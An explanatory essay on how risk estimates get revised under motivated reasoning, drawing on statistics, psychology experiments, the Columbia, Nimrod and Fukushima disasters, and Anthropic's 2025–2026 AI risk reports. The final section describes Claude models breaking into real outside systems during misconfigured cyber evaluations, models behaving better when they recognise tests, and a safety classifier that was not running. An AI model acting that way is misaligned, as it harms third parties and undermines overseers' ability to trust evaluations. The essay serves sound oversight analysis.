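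For risk estimates, the curse applies to the lowest estimate. With the standard deviation of 0.5 used above, the lowest of three independent estimates is typically 2.6 times too low. The lowest of five is about 3.8 times too low, and the lowest of 30 is more than ten times too low.

A developer who stops at the first pass needs an estimate that is low enough, not the lowest one. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes this version of the problem, in which people overvalue a prospect when they choose it because its estimate is above a threshold. Similarly, people underestimate a risk when they accept an estimate because it is below a threshold. In the first example, the unsafe system's true risk is typically about 5.5 times a passing estimate. Even the safe system's true risk, which is a third of the threshold, is typically 1.4 times a passing estimate. Repeating independent estimates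 until one passes makes false passes more common, but it doesn't change the typical size of the error in a passing estimate.

The usual remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler and a parallel paper published a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method treats each option as one of a group and pulls extreme estimates towards the group's typical value.

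Suppose experience suggests that the risks of a certain kind of system are centred on three times the threshold, with the same standard deviation as the errors in the estimates. A new system is estimated to have a risk of half the threshold. Experience and the estimate deserve equal weight, so the adjusted figure is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, at 1.2 times the threshold, and the system fails. But for a new technology there may be little experience to use, and a developer can choose a favourable starting belief as easily as a favourable assumption.

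### How far apart honest analysts can be

The standard deviation of 0.5 was an assumption. To find out how much estimates actually vary, European researchers have asked several teams to assess the same chemical plant.

Eleven teams took part in the first exercise, from 1988 to 1990. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, recall very large differences between the final results, but say that the causes could not be analysed in enough detail. A second exercise, from 1998 to 2001, was meant to find those causes. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, describe how seven teams analysed a plant that stored liquid ammonia, which forms a toxic cloud if it escapes. The teams received the same documents and could visit the site and question the staff.

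Six teams estimated how often each of a set of accidents would happen. A seventh only counted how many independent failures each accident would require. After comparing the first results, the researchers fixed some of the assumptions, such as the length of each pipe and the number of deliveries, and the teams calculated again. This table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest.

| Accident | First estimates | With common assumptions |
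|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 times | 6 times |
| The arm that unloads ships breaks or disconnects | 1,400 times | 615 times |
| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or disconnects | 25,000 times | 14,000 times |
| A truck's tank ruptures | 150 times | 3,100 times |

The teams disagreed about the 10-inch pipe mostly because they were assessing different things. One had counted 10 metres of pipe and others 800 or 900. Once they agreed on the length and on how much of the year the pipe was in use, their estimates were close.

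Estimates for the arm that unloads trucks differed because the teams made different judgements. One team considered four causes of the accident, including unintended truck movement and a faulty connection. Published failure rates existed for only one cause, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses largely determined its estimate. Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic. Without it, the remaining five estimates differ by a factor of 40. But the other teams may have been too optimistic if they left out ways for the arm to fail.

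The common assumptions widened the spread for the truck's tank, because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one. Lauridsen and colleagues say the spread generally fell to one or two orders of magnitude, except for the truck-unloading arm, but their figures for the truck's tank and the ship-unloading arm don't fit that description.

The teams also disagreed about how far a dangerous cloud would travel. For the rupture of a pressurised tank in still weather, their estimates of the distance at which the concentration could kill 1% of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For the large refrigerated tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that all the contents escaped at once, while others assumed that an outer concrete wall would hold the liquid.

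These differences affected the final results. Five teams mapped the area where a person who was always present would face a yearly risk of death above one in 100,000, and its average radius ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. The number of people affected by an accident with a frequency of one in 100,000 years ranged from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch limit for such an accident was 10 deaths, so every team that made the calculation would have rejected the plant. The researchers had invented a dense population around it, and with fewer neighbours the decision could have depended on which team did the analysis. The teams that estimated frequencies still agreed almost completely on which accidents were most and least likely.

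If six independent estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest is typically about 18 times the lowest. Across the 11 accidents in the exercise, the median ratio was 44, even with common assumptions. So 0.5 is not too high for this kind of work, although estimates may differ more between teams than between one team's successive revisions.

The exercise didn't decide whether the plant could operate, so the teams had no verdict to aim for. The spread in their results shows how far an analyst with a preferred verdict could shift the estimate. Someone who wanted a low frequency could choose a data source, a pipe length and a list of causes that a competent team had used in good faith. Some teams even took different failure rates from the same source. A team's stated uncertainty may not reveal how much the estimate depends on such choices. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise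 on system reliability in which individual teams' error ranges were much narrower than the spread between teams.

Later models of ammonia clouds still disagree. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* describes a comparison run from 2021 to 2024 in which 21 teams submitted 27 sets of predictions for field trials from decades earlier. Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE, 2022) reported that some predictions agreed well with the measurements, but that outliers spread the predicted concentrations over one to two orders of magnitude. In some trials, most models also tended to underpredict concentrations far from the release, an error that averaging the models would not remove.

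### Whether the smallest bound is still a bound

A developer could object that these problems affect best estimates, not conservative bounds. If several figures are all higher than the true risk, the smallest is too, so the developer may as well use it.

This is correct when the bounds are certain. For example, if one safeguard fails once in 100 demands and another once in 1,000, both figures are certain upper bounds on how often the two fail together, and the developer can safely use one in 1,000.

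Most bounds in a safety case are not certain. The method behind a 95% upper bound gives too low a figure up to 5% of the time. The smallest of several such bounds is too low whenever any one of them is. If the bounds are independent and each fails exactly 5% of the time, the smallest of two fails 9.8% of the time, the smallest of five 23% and the smallest of ten 40%. Dependence between the bounds usually lowers these rates, and if the bounds always fail together, the rate stays at 5%. But the developer can't claim 95% confidence in the smallest bound without showing that they do fail together, or applying a statistical correction for repeated looks.

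The objection is still partly right, because a conservative bound leaves a margin for estimates that come out low by chance. In the first example, a 95% upper bound would be 6.6 times the estimate. The system with a true risk of three times the threshold would pass on one bound 0.5% of the time and on at least one of five independent bounds 2.3% of the time, compared with 17% and 61% for best estimates. The margin protects least when the true risk is just above the threshold, where the system would pass on one bound about 5% of the time and on at least one of five about 23% of the time.

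A developer loses this protection by switching from bounds to best estimates partway through the series. The developer in the invented misuse example made this switch by replacing the assumed 0.5 with the testers' observed success rate of 0.1. If the testers made only 30 attempts, the AI model passes when judged by the observed rate but fails when judged by the upper bound on that rate.

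## Engineering cases in which unwelcome estimates were explained away

The selective-correction calculation assumes that people look for errors in a high risk estimate but not in a low one. Psychologists have seen volunteers treat unwelcome results this way. Accident inquiries have found engineers and managers doing something similar with real warnings, although inquiries only examine cases that ended badly.

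### Experiments on uneven scrutiny

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied how much evidence people want before they accept a conclusion. According to a summary by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, volunteers put saliva on a strip that supposedly tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some were told that green meant they were healthy, others that it meant they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. The people hoping for green watched it much longer than the others before accepting the result.

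In another of the experiments, volunteers judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with damning information about him, and could stop once they were sure. According to Gilbert in Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something nice to say, while people who disliked him soon stopped.

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, used a well-known logic puzzle. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that every vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Only about 20% of people solve the puzzle, and most of the others overlook the 7.

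In the first study, 44 students filled in a questionnaire and learned whether their emotions were unusually strong and changeable or unusually steady. They then chose cards to test a claim that everyone of one emotional type in a group of monks and rabbis had died early. When the claim concerned their own type, and so implied that they might die early, 46% of the students chose the right two cards, compared with 10% when it concerned the other type.

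The second study asked 80 students to test stereotypes. Of those testing a negative stereotype about their own group, 52% chose correctly, compared with 16% of everyone else. Familiarity with the group doesn't explain the difference, because only 14% of students testing a flattering stereotype about their own group chose correctly.

The students who disliked the claim reasoned better than the others. Similarly, an engineer who looks for faults in an unwelcome risk figure may find real errors in it, but miss evidence that could disprove a welcome one.

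These samples were small. In the first study, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 12 to 60 percentage points. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* used a later version of the puzzle, with claims about the 2012 American presidential election, and found a more complicated pattern that depended on people's politics, the predicted winner and whether the vote had already happened. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2019) provides broader support. It combined 51 experiments and found that people judge information more favourably when it suits their political side.

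Other psychologists doubt that motives explain all of this. *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that many of these experiments can't separate what people want to believe from what they already believed. Looking harder at a result that contradicts a lot of earlier evidence is reasonable. An engineer may doubt an alarming figure because many similar alarms have been false, which can look like wishful thinking. Dawson and colleagues also note that people usually accept an unwelcome claim when the evidence for it is strong. Uneven scrutiny therefore matters most when the evidence is weak, as it often is for rare disasters.

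### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle relied on its heat shield to survive re-entry. Tiles covered the underside of the wing, and panels of a harder material, reinforced carbon-carbon, covered its leading edge. NASA and its contractors had 16 days to work out whether the foam had done serious damage.

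The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives an almost hourly account of what they did. A Boeing engineer used a program called Crater, which predicts how deep debris will penetrate a tile:

p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 d ρ₁^0.27 (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) ρ₂^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole, L and d are the length and width of the debris, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the densities of the debris and the tile, V is the speed of the impact into the tile, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S is the tile's strength. The calculated hole was deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium frame to the heat of re-entry.

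The engineers assessing the debris decided that the real damage would be less severe than Crater predicted. They regarded the tool as conservative because, in earlier tests, it had predicted deeper holes than the debris made. It also did not account for a dense lower layer in each tile, which they expected to stop the foam.

But the earlier tests had used pieces of up to three cubic inches, and the foam that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches. For debris of a given shape, density and speed, Crater predicts a hole whose depth is proportional to the width of the debris. A piece with 400 times the volume is about seven times as wide, so the predicted hole is about seven times as deep. Nobody had tested whether real tiles behave that way. Crater's record of overestimating damage came only from small debris, and the board found that the engineers had no theory or experiments to justify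 assuming the same for large debris.

The engineers treated the leading edge similarly. A related formula, checked in 1984 against small pieces of ice, predicted that debris would penetrate the carbon panels if it hit them at more than 15 degrees. On one possible path, the foam would have hit a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that it would not penetrate at that angle. Some were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

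The engineers knew how uncertain they were, and told their manager that they were using Crater far outside its database and did not know exactly where the foam had hit. The board counted three separate requests for military images of the wing. Linda Ham, the chair of the mission management team, stopped the effort to get them after establishing that nobody had a formal "requirement" for them. The engineers then had to show a "mandatory" need for the images, although they wanted them because they could not tell how bad the damage was. The board concluded that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof by asking the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

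Managers had also made up their minds early. A log entry from the day after launch, before any analysis had started, records their low level of concern. Five days later Ham asked two colleagues whether they could say that foam from the tank could never endanger the shuttle, because foam is so light. One answered "NO" and listed the carbon panels among the vulnerable places. At the time, NASA was trying to finish a stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004 and had sent employees a screensaver counting down to that date. The board thought the deadline might have subtly influenced how managers handled the foam.

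Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. In July, investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a carbon panel. Graham Warwick reported that the foam made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

The engineers were probably right that Crater's alarming figure for the tiles was too high, although they had no good evidence for thinking so. When investigators fired foam at tiles on a landing-gear door, the first shots caused only minor damage (Spaceflight Now, *Initial foam tests cause only minor damage to shuttle tiles*, 2003). The results allowed the board to rule out the door as the place where hot gas got in (The Washington Times, 2003). The fatal mistake was about the carbon panels, which got much less attention.

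Even there, the size of the hole surprised the people running the test, because an earlier shot had only cracked a panel. On 27 January a manager asked several engineers whether they agreed there was no danger to the flight, and all of them said yes, though most still wanted the images. So managers did not simply overrule the engineers' conclusion.

### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which concluded that fuel had probably leaked or overflowed and ignited on a very hot air duct.

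This is the only one of these accidents in which the warning was part of a formal safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up most of the case between 2001 and 2004. The case listed the hazard that later destroyed the aircraft as H73, a fire in a compartment where the hot duct ran close to fuel pipes. But when the company presented its work as complete, about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and about 30% "unclassified", many with a note that they needed further work. Haddon-Cave found that the company had deliberately withheld these figures from its customer.

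A project team at the Ministry of Defence then graded the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable". The grade depended on rating a fire there as improbable, the category for events that might happen to one or two aircraft in the life of the whole fleet. Haddon-Cave thought the work was poor because the people writing the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, having flown for over 30 years, and so treated the case as paperwork. The engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging people to think this way.

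There was evidence against the grade at the time. The air force's board of inquiry found that the fleet had averaged about 40 fuel leaks a year between 1980 and 2005. In November 2004, while work on the hazards continued, part of the same hot-air system burst on another Nimrod in flight.

Thirty years of flying without such a fire is real evidence, and the best argument for the people who relied on it. Most of the 40 leaks a year were presumably small and nowhere near the duct. But by the 3/n rule, 30 years without a fire supports an upper bound of only about one fire every ten years across the fleet. Conditions also changed over that period. The air force added air-to-air refuelling in 1982, during the Falklands War, so the earlier years of safe flying are not evidence about fuel that overflows while an aircraft refuels in flight.

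In the Nimrod safety case, the hazard went from ungraded to acceptable without the analysis that should have come first, and nobody refined a number downwards.

### Fukushima

Four of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. In 2002 the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), checked the plant against a tsunami of 5.7 metres.

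That summer a government earthquake research body published a "long-term evaluation". It estimated a 20% chance that a large tsunami-generating earthquake would strike somewhere along the Japan Trench, off the country's north-east coast, within 30 years. For any one stretch, such as the one off Fukushima, the estimate was about 6%. In March 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that such an earthquake could raise the water at the plant to 15.7 metres, more than five metres above the ground around the reactors.

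Staff presented the result to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, that June. In July he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose method TEPCO had used for its earlier figure, to study whether the evaluation's assumption was right. TEPCO planned to act on the society's answer, but meanwhile it built no sea wall and did not make the reactor buildings watertight. It gave the 15.7-metre figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site, flooding the area around the reactors to a height of up to about 15 metres. The plant lost nearly all its power, and three reactors melted down.

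TEPCO argued that the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate came from a trial calculation based on an unproven hypothesis. There was no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima, and the research body itself had rated its confidence in the location and probability as C on a scale from A to D. Referring a disputed scientific question to a professional society is also normal. But an internal TEPCO reform group conceded in 2012 that the company could have prepared better, and that it had feared having to shut down its plants if it admitted they needed more protection.

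Japanese courts have considered the estimate several times, and disagreed:

| Date | Court | Case | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Criminal charges against three former executives | Acquitted them |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Residents' claims against the state | Rejected the claims, because the measures the state could have ordered would probably not have prevented the accident |
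| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Shareholders' claim against former executives | Found the evaluation reliable enough to require action, and ordered four executives to pay about 13 trillion yen |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Appeal in the criminal case | Upheld the acquittals |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Final appeal in the criminal case | Upheld the acquittals of the two surviving defendants |
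| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Appeal in the shareholders' case | Overturned the order to pay |

The June 2022 ruling raises a different question from the others, which is whether a sea wall designed for the 15.7-metre wave would have kept the water out. It might not have, because the real earthquake was far larger than the one in the evaluation and the water came from a different direction. For the same reason, the 15.7-metre figure was close to the real flood partly by coincidence. The judges in the shareholders' case the following month thought that watertight doors would have saved the plant.

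By 2025 the higher courts had accepted that the evaluation was too uncertain to make the executives liable, but that doesn't mean the plant was safe enough. Criminal and civil courts ask whether a prosecutor or claimant has proved fault, whereas in a safety case the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable. The evaluation's 6% chance in 30 years is about one in 500 a year. Even if TEPCO had thought the evaluation only 10% likely to be right, the risk would have been about one in 5,000 a year, assuming that such an earthquake would have flooded the reactors. That is twice the limit of one in 10,000 that the IAEA's safety advisers had proposed for severe core damage at existing plants. This calculation somewhat overstates the risk, because not every earthquake in the evaluation would have produced the highest wave. But doubt about the evaluation was still a poor reason to treat the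 risk as zero for three years.

### What hindsight does to the evidence

People who know that a disaster happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked one group of volunteers to decide, as if at a planning hearing, whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Another group read parallel evidence as if at a trial after a flood, and judged whether the city had been negligent not to take them. Three quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions, but most of the second group thought the city had been negligent. A procedure meant to counteract hindsight made no significant difference.

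Investigators already know how an accident happened, so they can pick out the one relevant warning from the many that came to nothing. Facts recorded before the accident are therefore more reliable evidence than later judgements about what managers "should have realised". The size of Crater's test pieces, the yearly count of fuel leaks and the date of the tsunami calculation would be the same if nothing had gone wrong.

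The selection of cases is a bigger problem. Suppose engineers discount 1,000 alarming estimates and are right about 990 of them. The ten mistakes cause ten accidents, and ten inquiries each find that somebody explained away a warning. Nobody holds an inquiry into the other 990. A reader of the ten reports might conclude that discounting an alarming estimate is nearly always wrong, even though these engineers were right 99% of the time.

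Accident reports can show how a bad revision happens, but not how often revisions are bad. Estimating that rate would require a sample of revisions chosen without regard to their outcomes. Even a 1% error rate could be far too high if each error kills people.

### A revision that held up

NASA handled a similar problem well on a later shuttle flight. On 8 August 2007, 58 seconds after the shuttle Endeavour launched, debris from the fuel tank gouged its underside. The gouge was about 9 by 5 centimetres, according to *NASA Performs Tests on Shuttle Tile Damage*, and went through the tile to the felt beneath.

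This time NASA measured the damage. Astronauts scanned the gouge with lasers on the end of a boom, which gave engineers a three-dimensional map, according to NASASpaceflight's *Endeavour suffered no heat damage* (2007). The engineers used the map to calculate how hot gas would flow inside the gouge. They also cut identical damage into real tiles and tested them in an arc jet, which reproduces the heat of re-entry. The chair of the mission management team, John Shannon, told Spaceflight Now that this would "ground the analysis models with actual test data".

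Shannon told Spaceflight Now that he was uncomfortable leaving repair options until the tests were finished, so the crew rehearsed a repair that nobody had ever attempted. The tests showed no heating problem beneath the damaged tile, and most of the groups consulted agreed to fly home without repairing it. Satellite Today (2007) reported that one engineering group at Johnson Space Center would have preferred a repair, although it did not claim that re-entry would be gravely dangerous. Endeavour landed safely with the gouge unrepaired.

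Managers wanted a particular verdict here too. NASASpaceflight's *Arc Jet testing on tile damage encouraging* (2007) quotes a stated preference for clearing the shuttle "through analysis without repair", but wanting good news evidently doesn't have to spoil an analysis.

However, less was at stake than on Columbia. CBS News reported that the gouge was too small to destroy the shuttle, and that the worry was damage to the frame and long repairs after landing. NASA also had the earlier accident in mind, and had inspection equipment that Columbia had lacked. A safe landing by itself is weak evidence that the decision was sound, because shuttles had landed safely after many earlier foam strikes. The tests on exact copies of the damage are much better evidence.

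### Signs worth checking

Comparing the three accidents with Endeavour helps show which warning signs are useful. A sign that also appears in Endeavour, the successful case, isn't enough reason to reject a revision.

| | Columbia | Nimrod | Fukushima | Endeavour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why people set the alarming result aside | The program was "conservative" | The aircraft had a long safe record | The earthquake hypothesis was unproven | Tests on copies of the damage found no danger |
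| What further study they ordered after the bad news | Analysis, but managers refused images | "Further work" that left hazards open | A review by a professional society | Scans, calculations and furnace tests |
| What protection they arranged meanwhile | None | None against this fire | None against the larger wave | A repair, ready to use |
| How far they stretched the evidence | To debris 400 times larger than in the tests | To conditions that much of the record did not cover | To a coast where the record might have been too short | Hardly at all |

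Engineers can justify ignoring a result because it is conservative only if somebody knows how conservative it is in the case at hand. Crater had overestimated damage from small debris, so the Columbia engineers also called its result for the foam conservative, although nobody knew whether the program would overestimate or underestimate the damage from that piece. People in the Nimrod and Fukushima cases didn't use the word in this way, but they also dismissed a possible danger without working out how likely it was.

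Engineers in the successful case also ordered more study only after bad news. Endeavour's engineers tested tiles in a furnace because the shuttle had been damaged during launch. But their study could be finished before the shuttle had to land, and a repair was ready if the result was bad. TEPCO's study had no such deadline, and the reactors kept running without the protection that a bad result would have required.

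Use of a model outside its tested range is the easiest of these signs to check, because it only requires comparing two sets of numbers. It makes reassuring results doubtful too. If Crater had predicted a shallow scratch, that result would have been just as unreliable.

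## How AI developers' risk reports reach and revise their verdicts

AI developers publish risk verdicts before the outcome is known, unlike the accident inquiries, which judged old warnings in hindsight. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published enough of these verdicts for a reader to follow the revisions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of them.

### From "very low" to "low"

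Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote Anthropic's first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties the company might later have under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. They looked at misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. They concluded that the risk of a misaligned model contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

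| Report | Models | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| Sabotage report, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Company-wide report, February 2026 | Opus 4.6 and less capable models | Very low |
| Mythos Preview report, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
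| Company-wide report, August 2026 | Models up to 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also argued that the pilot's verdict would hold for future models within a stated scope. This saves work, but someone has to check that each new model is within that scope.

Anthropic wrote a separate risk report for Opus 4.6 because it had promised one for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It made that promise to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model could do. The promise worked like a default assumption, because Anthropic accepted a stricter duty without first proving that the model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic still had to make a subjective judgment about how much risk the model posed.

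The verdict on Opus 4.6 assumed that Anthropic's security and monitoring safeguards were in place. METR (2026) agreed with the verdict but had reservations about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it kept the same risk label but gave a more pessimistic description. It had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed significant risks at that level of capability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. In what appears to be the earlier of two versions of the report, Anthropic believed it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. In the other, it claimed an achievable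 path only to "significant improvement" in the kinds of misalignment it had already identified, a weaker claim that the label did not reflect.

Which models a report covers matters as much as its wording. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on the blog thezvi, reprints a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company first had Mythos-class models in February. The February argument about automated research covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so by the end of that month it left out Anthropic's most capable model. The August report has a wider scope and includes Model 2, which Anthropic's staff used heavily but the company did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

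### The misalignment argument, claim by claim

In August, Anthropic divided its argument about misalignment into eight claims.

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong covert capabilities in the models | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context | Low |
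| 5 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | Whether the threat modelling is sufficient | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose | Low |

Covert capabilities are abilities to do harm without anyone noticing. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in almost every situation, and context-dependent misalignment only in certain ones.

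In simplified form, the argument treats the total risk as a sum:

risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent + engineered + anything the threat model omits.

Each term is the chance that the problem exists multiplied by the chance that it leads to a catastrophe the safeguards fail to stop. Claim 1 lowers several terms together, because a model that cannot act unnoticed is easier to stop. If claim 7 is right, the last term is small.

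Anthropic can measure parts of this. Testers can run exercises to find out what a model can do unnoticed, and an alignment assessment records how the model behaves in test situations. Anthropic has also evaluated its automated monitoring. But every entry in the table's last column is a judgement. No test can count undiscovered kinds of misalignment or threats that nobody has thought of, so claims 3, 4 and 7 have to be inferred from other evidence.

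Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" in claim 3 with four weaker claims:

- Experience with its earlier models suggests that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes that researchers designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The processes that trained these particular models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

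None of the four pieces of evidence is as strong as the conclusion, so the conclusion depends on how they combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each figure is the probability someone starting at even odds would assign after seeing that piece of evidence alone. If the four pieces are independent, they combine to odds of about 55 to 1 against (1.8%). If they all repeat the same information, the probability stays at about 20%.

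The two kinds of evidence probably overlap somewhat, since Anthropic's experience with earlier models presumably comes in part from similar assessments. If a family of models behaves well whenever it recognises a test, both kinds of evidence would look reassuring. Anthropic lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. It also warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make earlier models a poor guide to later ones.

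The overlap matters more because, in claim 6, Anthropic considers mitigation only "somewhat likely" if unknown pervasive misalignment exists. This part of the verdict therefore relies mainly on the misalignment not existing. If mitigation failed 40% of the time, raising the probability of such misalignment from 1.8% to 20% would raise the chance that it exists and goes unmitigated from 0.7% to 8%. The chance of a catastrophe would be lower in each case, because the model would also have to be able and inclined to cause one.

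Anthropic further divides claim 5 by where the harm would start. It thinks a catastrophe is less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from its own internal use, but it rates mitigation of harm from customers' use as only "somewhat likely".

The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is about Claude models. Claude may find errors that people can check, but its general approval would be much weaker evidence that the assessment is sound, since a misaligned model would also have a reason to approve.

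METR's outside review came on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. The blog thezvi says the review questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Reviewers who have only the report can judge whether its conclusion follows from the evidence it describes, but not whether that description is complete.

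### Why the rating rose

Anthropic attributed the rise from "very low" to "low" to cybersecurity incidents involving its models, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

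Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents, but no others as severe.

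Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000. But this rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the models were doing cybersecurity exercises without the safeguards of Anthropic's released models. Claude had also been told that nothing around it was real. According to a list of criticisms in thezvi, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

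The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real systems, but it doesn't settle whether Claude should have noticed they were real and stopped. A risk estimate also has to include harm from a model that misunderstands its situation. And the incidents are evidence about Anthropic's safeguards whatever Claude intended, because the isolation everyone was relying on had failed.

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating to "low" while acknowledging that the existing evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Choosing the higher of two ratings that fit the evidence makes sense if understating the risk is worse than overstating it. A developer that wanted only a favourable verdict would have kept a rating it thought it could defend, so the change is good evidence against motivated revision here. But the change may have had few drawbacks for Anthropic, because "low" is still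 a reassuring rating and, according to Axios, the company was not slowing development broadly.

It is also hard to say how much of the rise was a correction. The most capable model assessed in February was Opus 4.6, and by August the assessment focused on Mythos 5 and Model 2. The risk may have grown because the models were more capable, or the February rating may have been too low for the models it covered. The January incident slightly supports the second explanation, because an early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into a real system when Anthropic rated the model in February, and nobody at the company knew.

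### A safeguard that was not running

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It released the first models with these safeguards in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026, eleven months later, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

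Anthropic revised its estimate of the risk from existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons after learning new information about a safeguard that it had believed was already working when it published its February report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, describes the change as retroactive and adds that neither this rating nor the misalignment rating rose above "low".

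An invented example shows why such a gap can matter more than the accuracy of the classifiers. Suppose they stop 95% of dangerous requests, but one request in ten never reaches them. The share that gets through is then

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145,

or almost three times the 5% that a test of the classifiers would suggest. Halving the classifiers' error rate would lower the total only to about 12%. Closing the gap would bring it down to 5%.

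The real effect was probably smaller, since a company can identify its contractors more easily than anonymous members of the public. But testing the classifiers, however thoroughly, would not have exposed the problem, so a developer who takes credit for a safeguard needs to check where it runs as well as how well it works.

Anthropic's disclosure of its mistakes counts in its favour. The blog thezvi says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, but not that the company would reveal them all.

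### A staff survey as evidence

Besides misalignment and weapons, these reports cover the risk that AI models might take over or greatly speed up research, including research on AI itself, so that dangerous capabilities arrive faster than people can prepare for them. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from this as very low.

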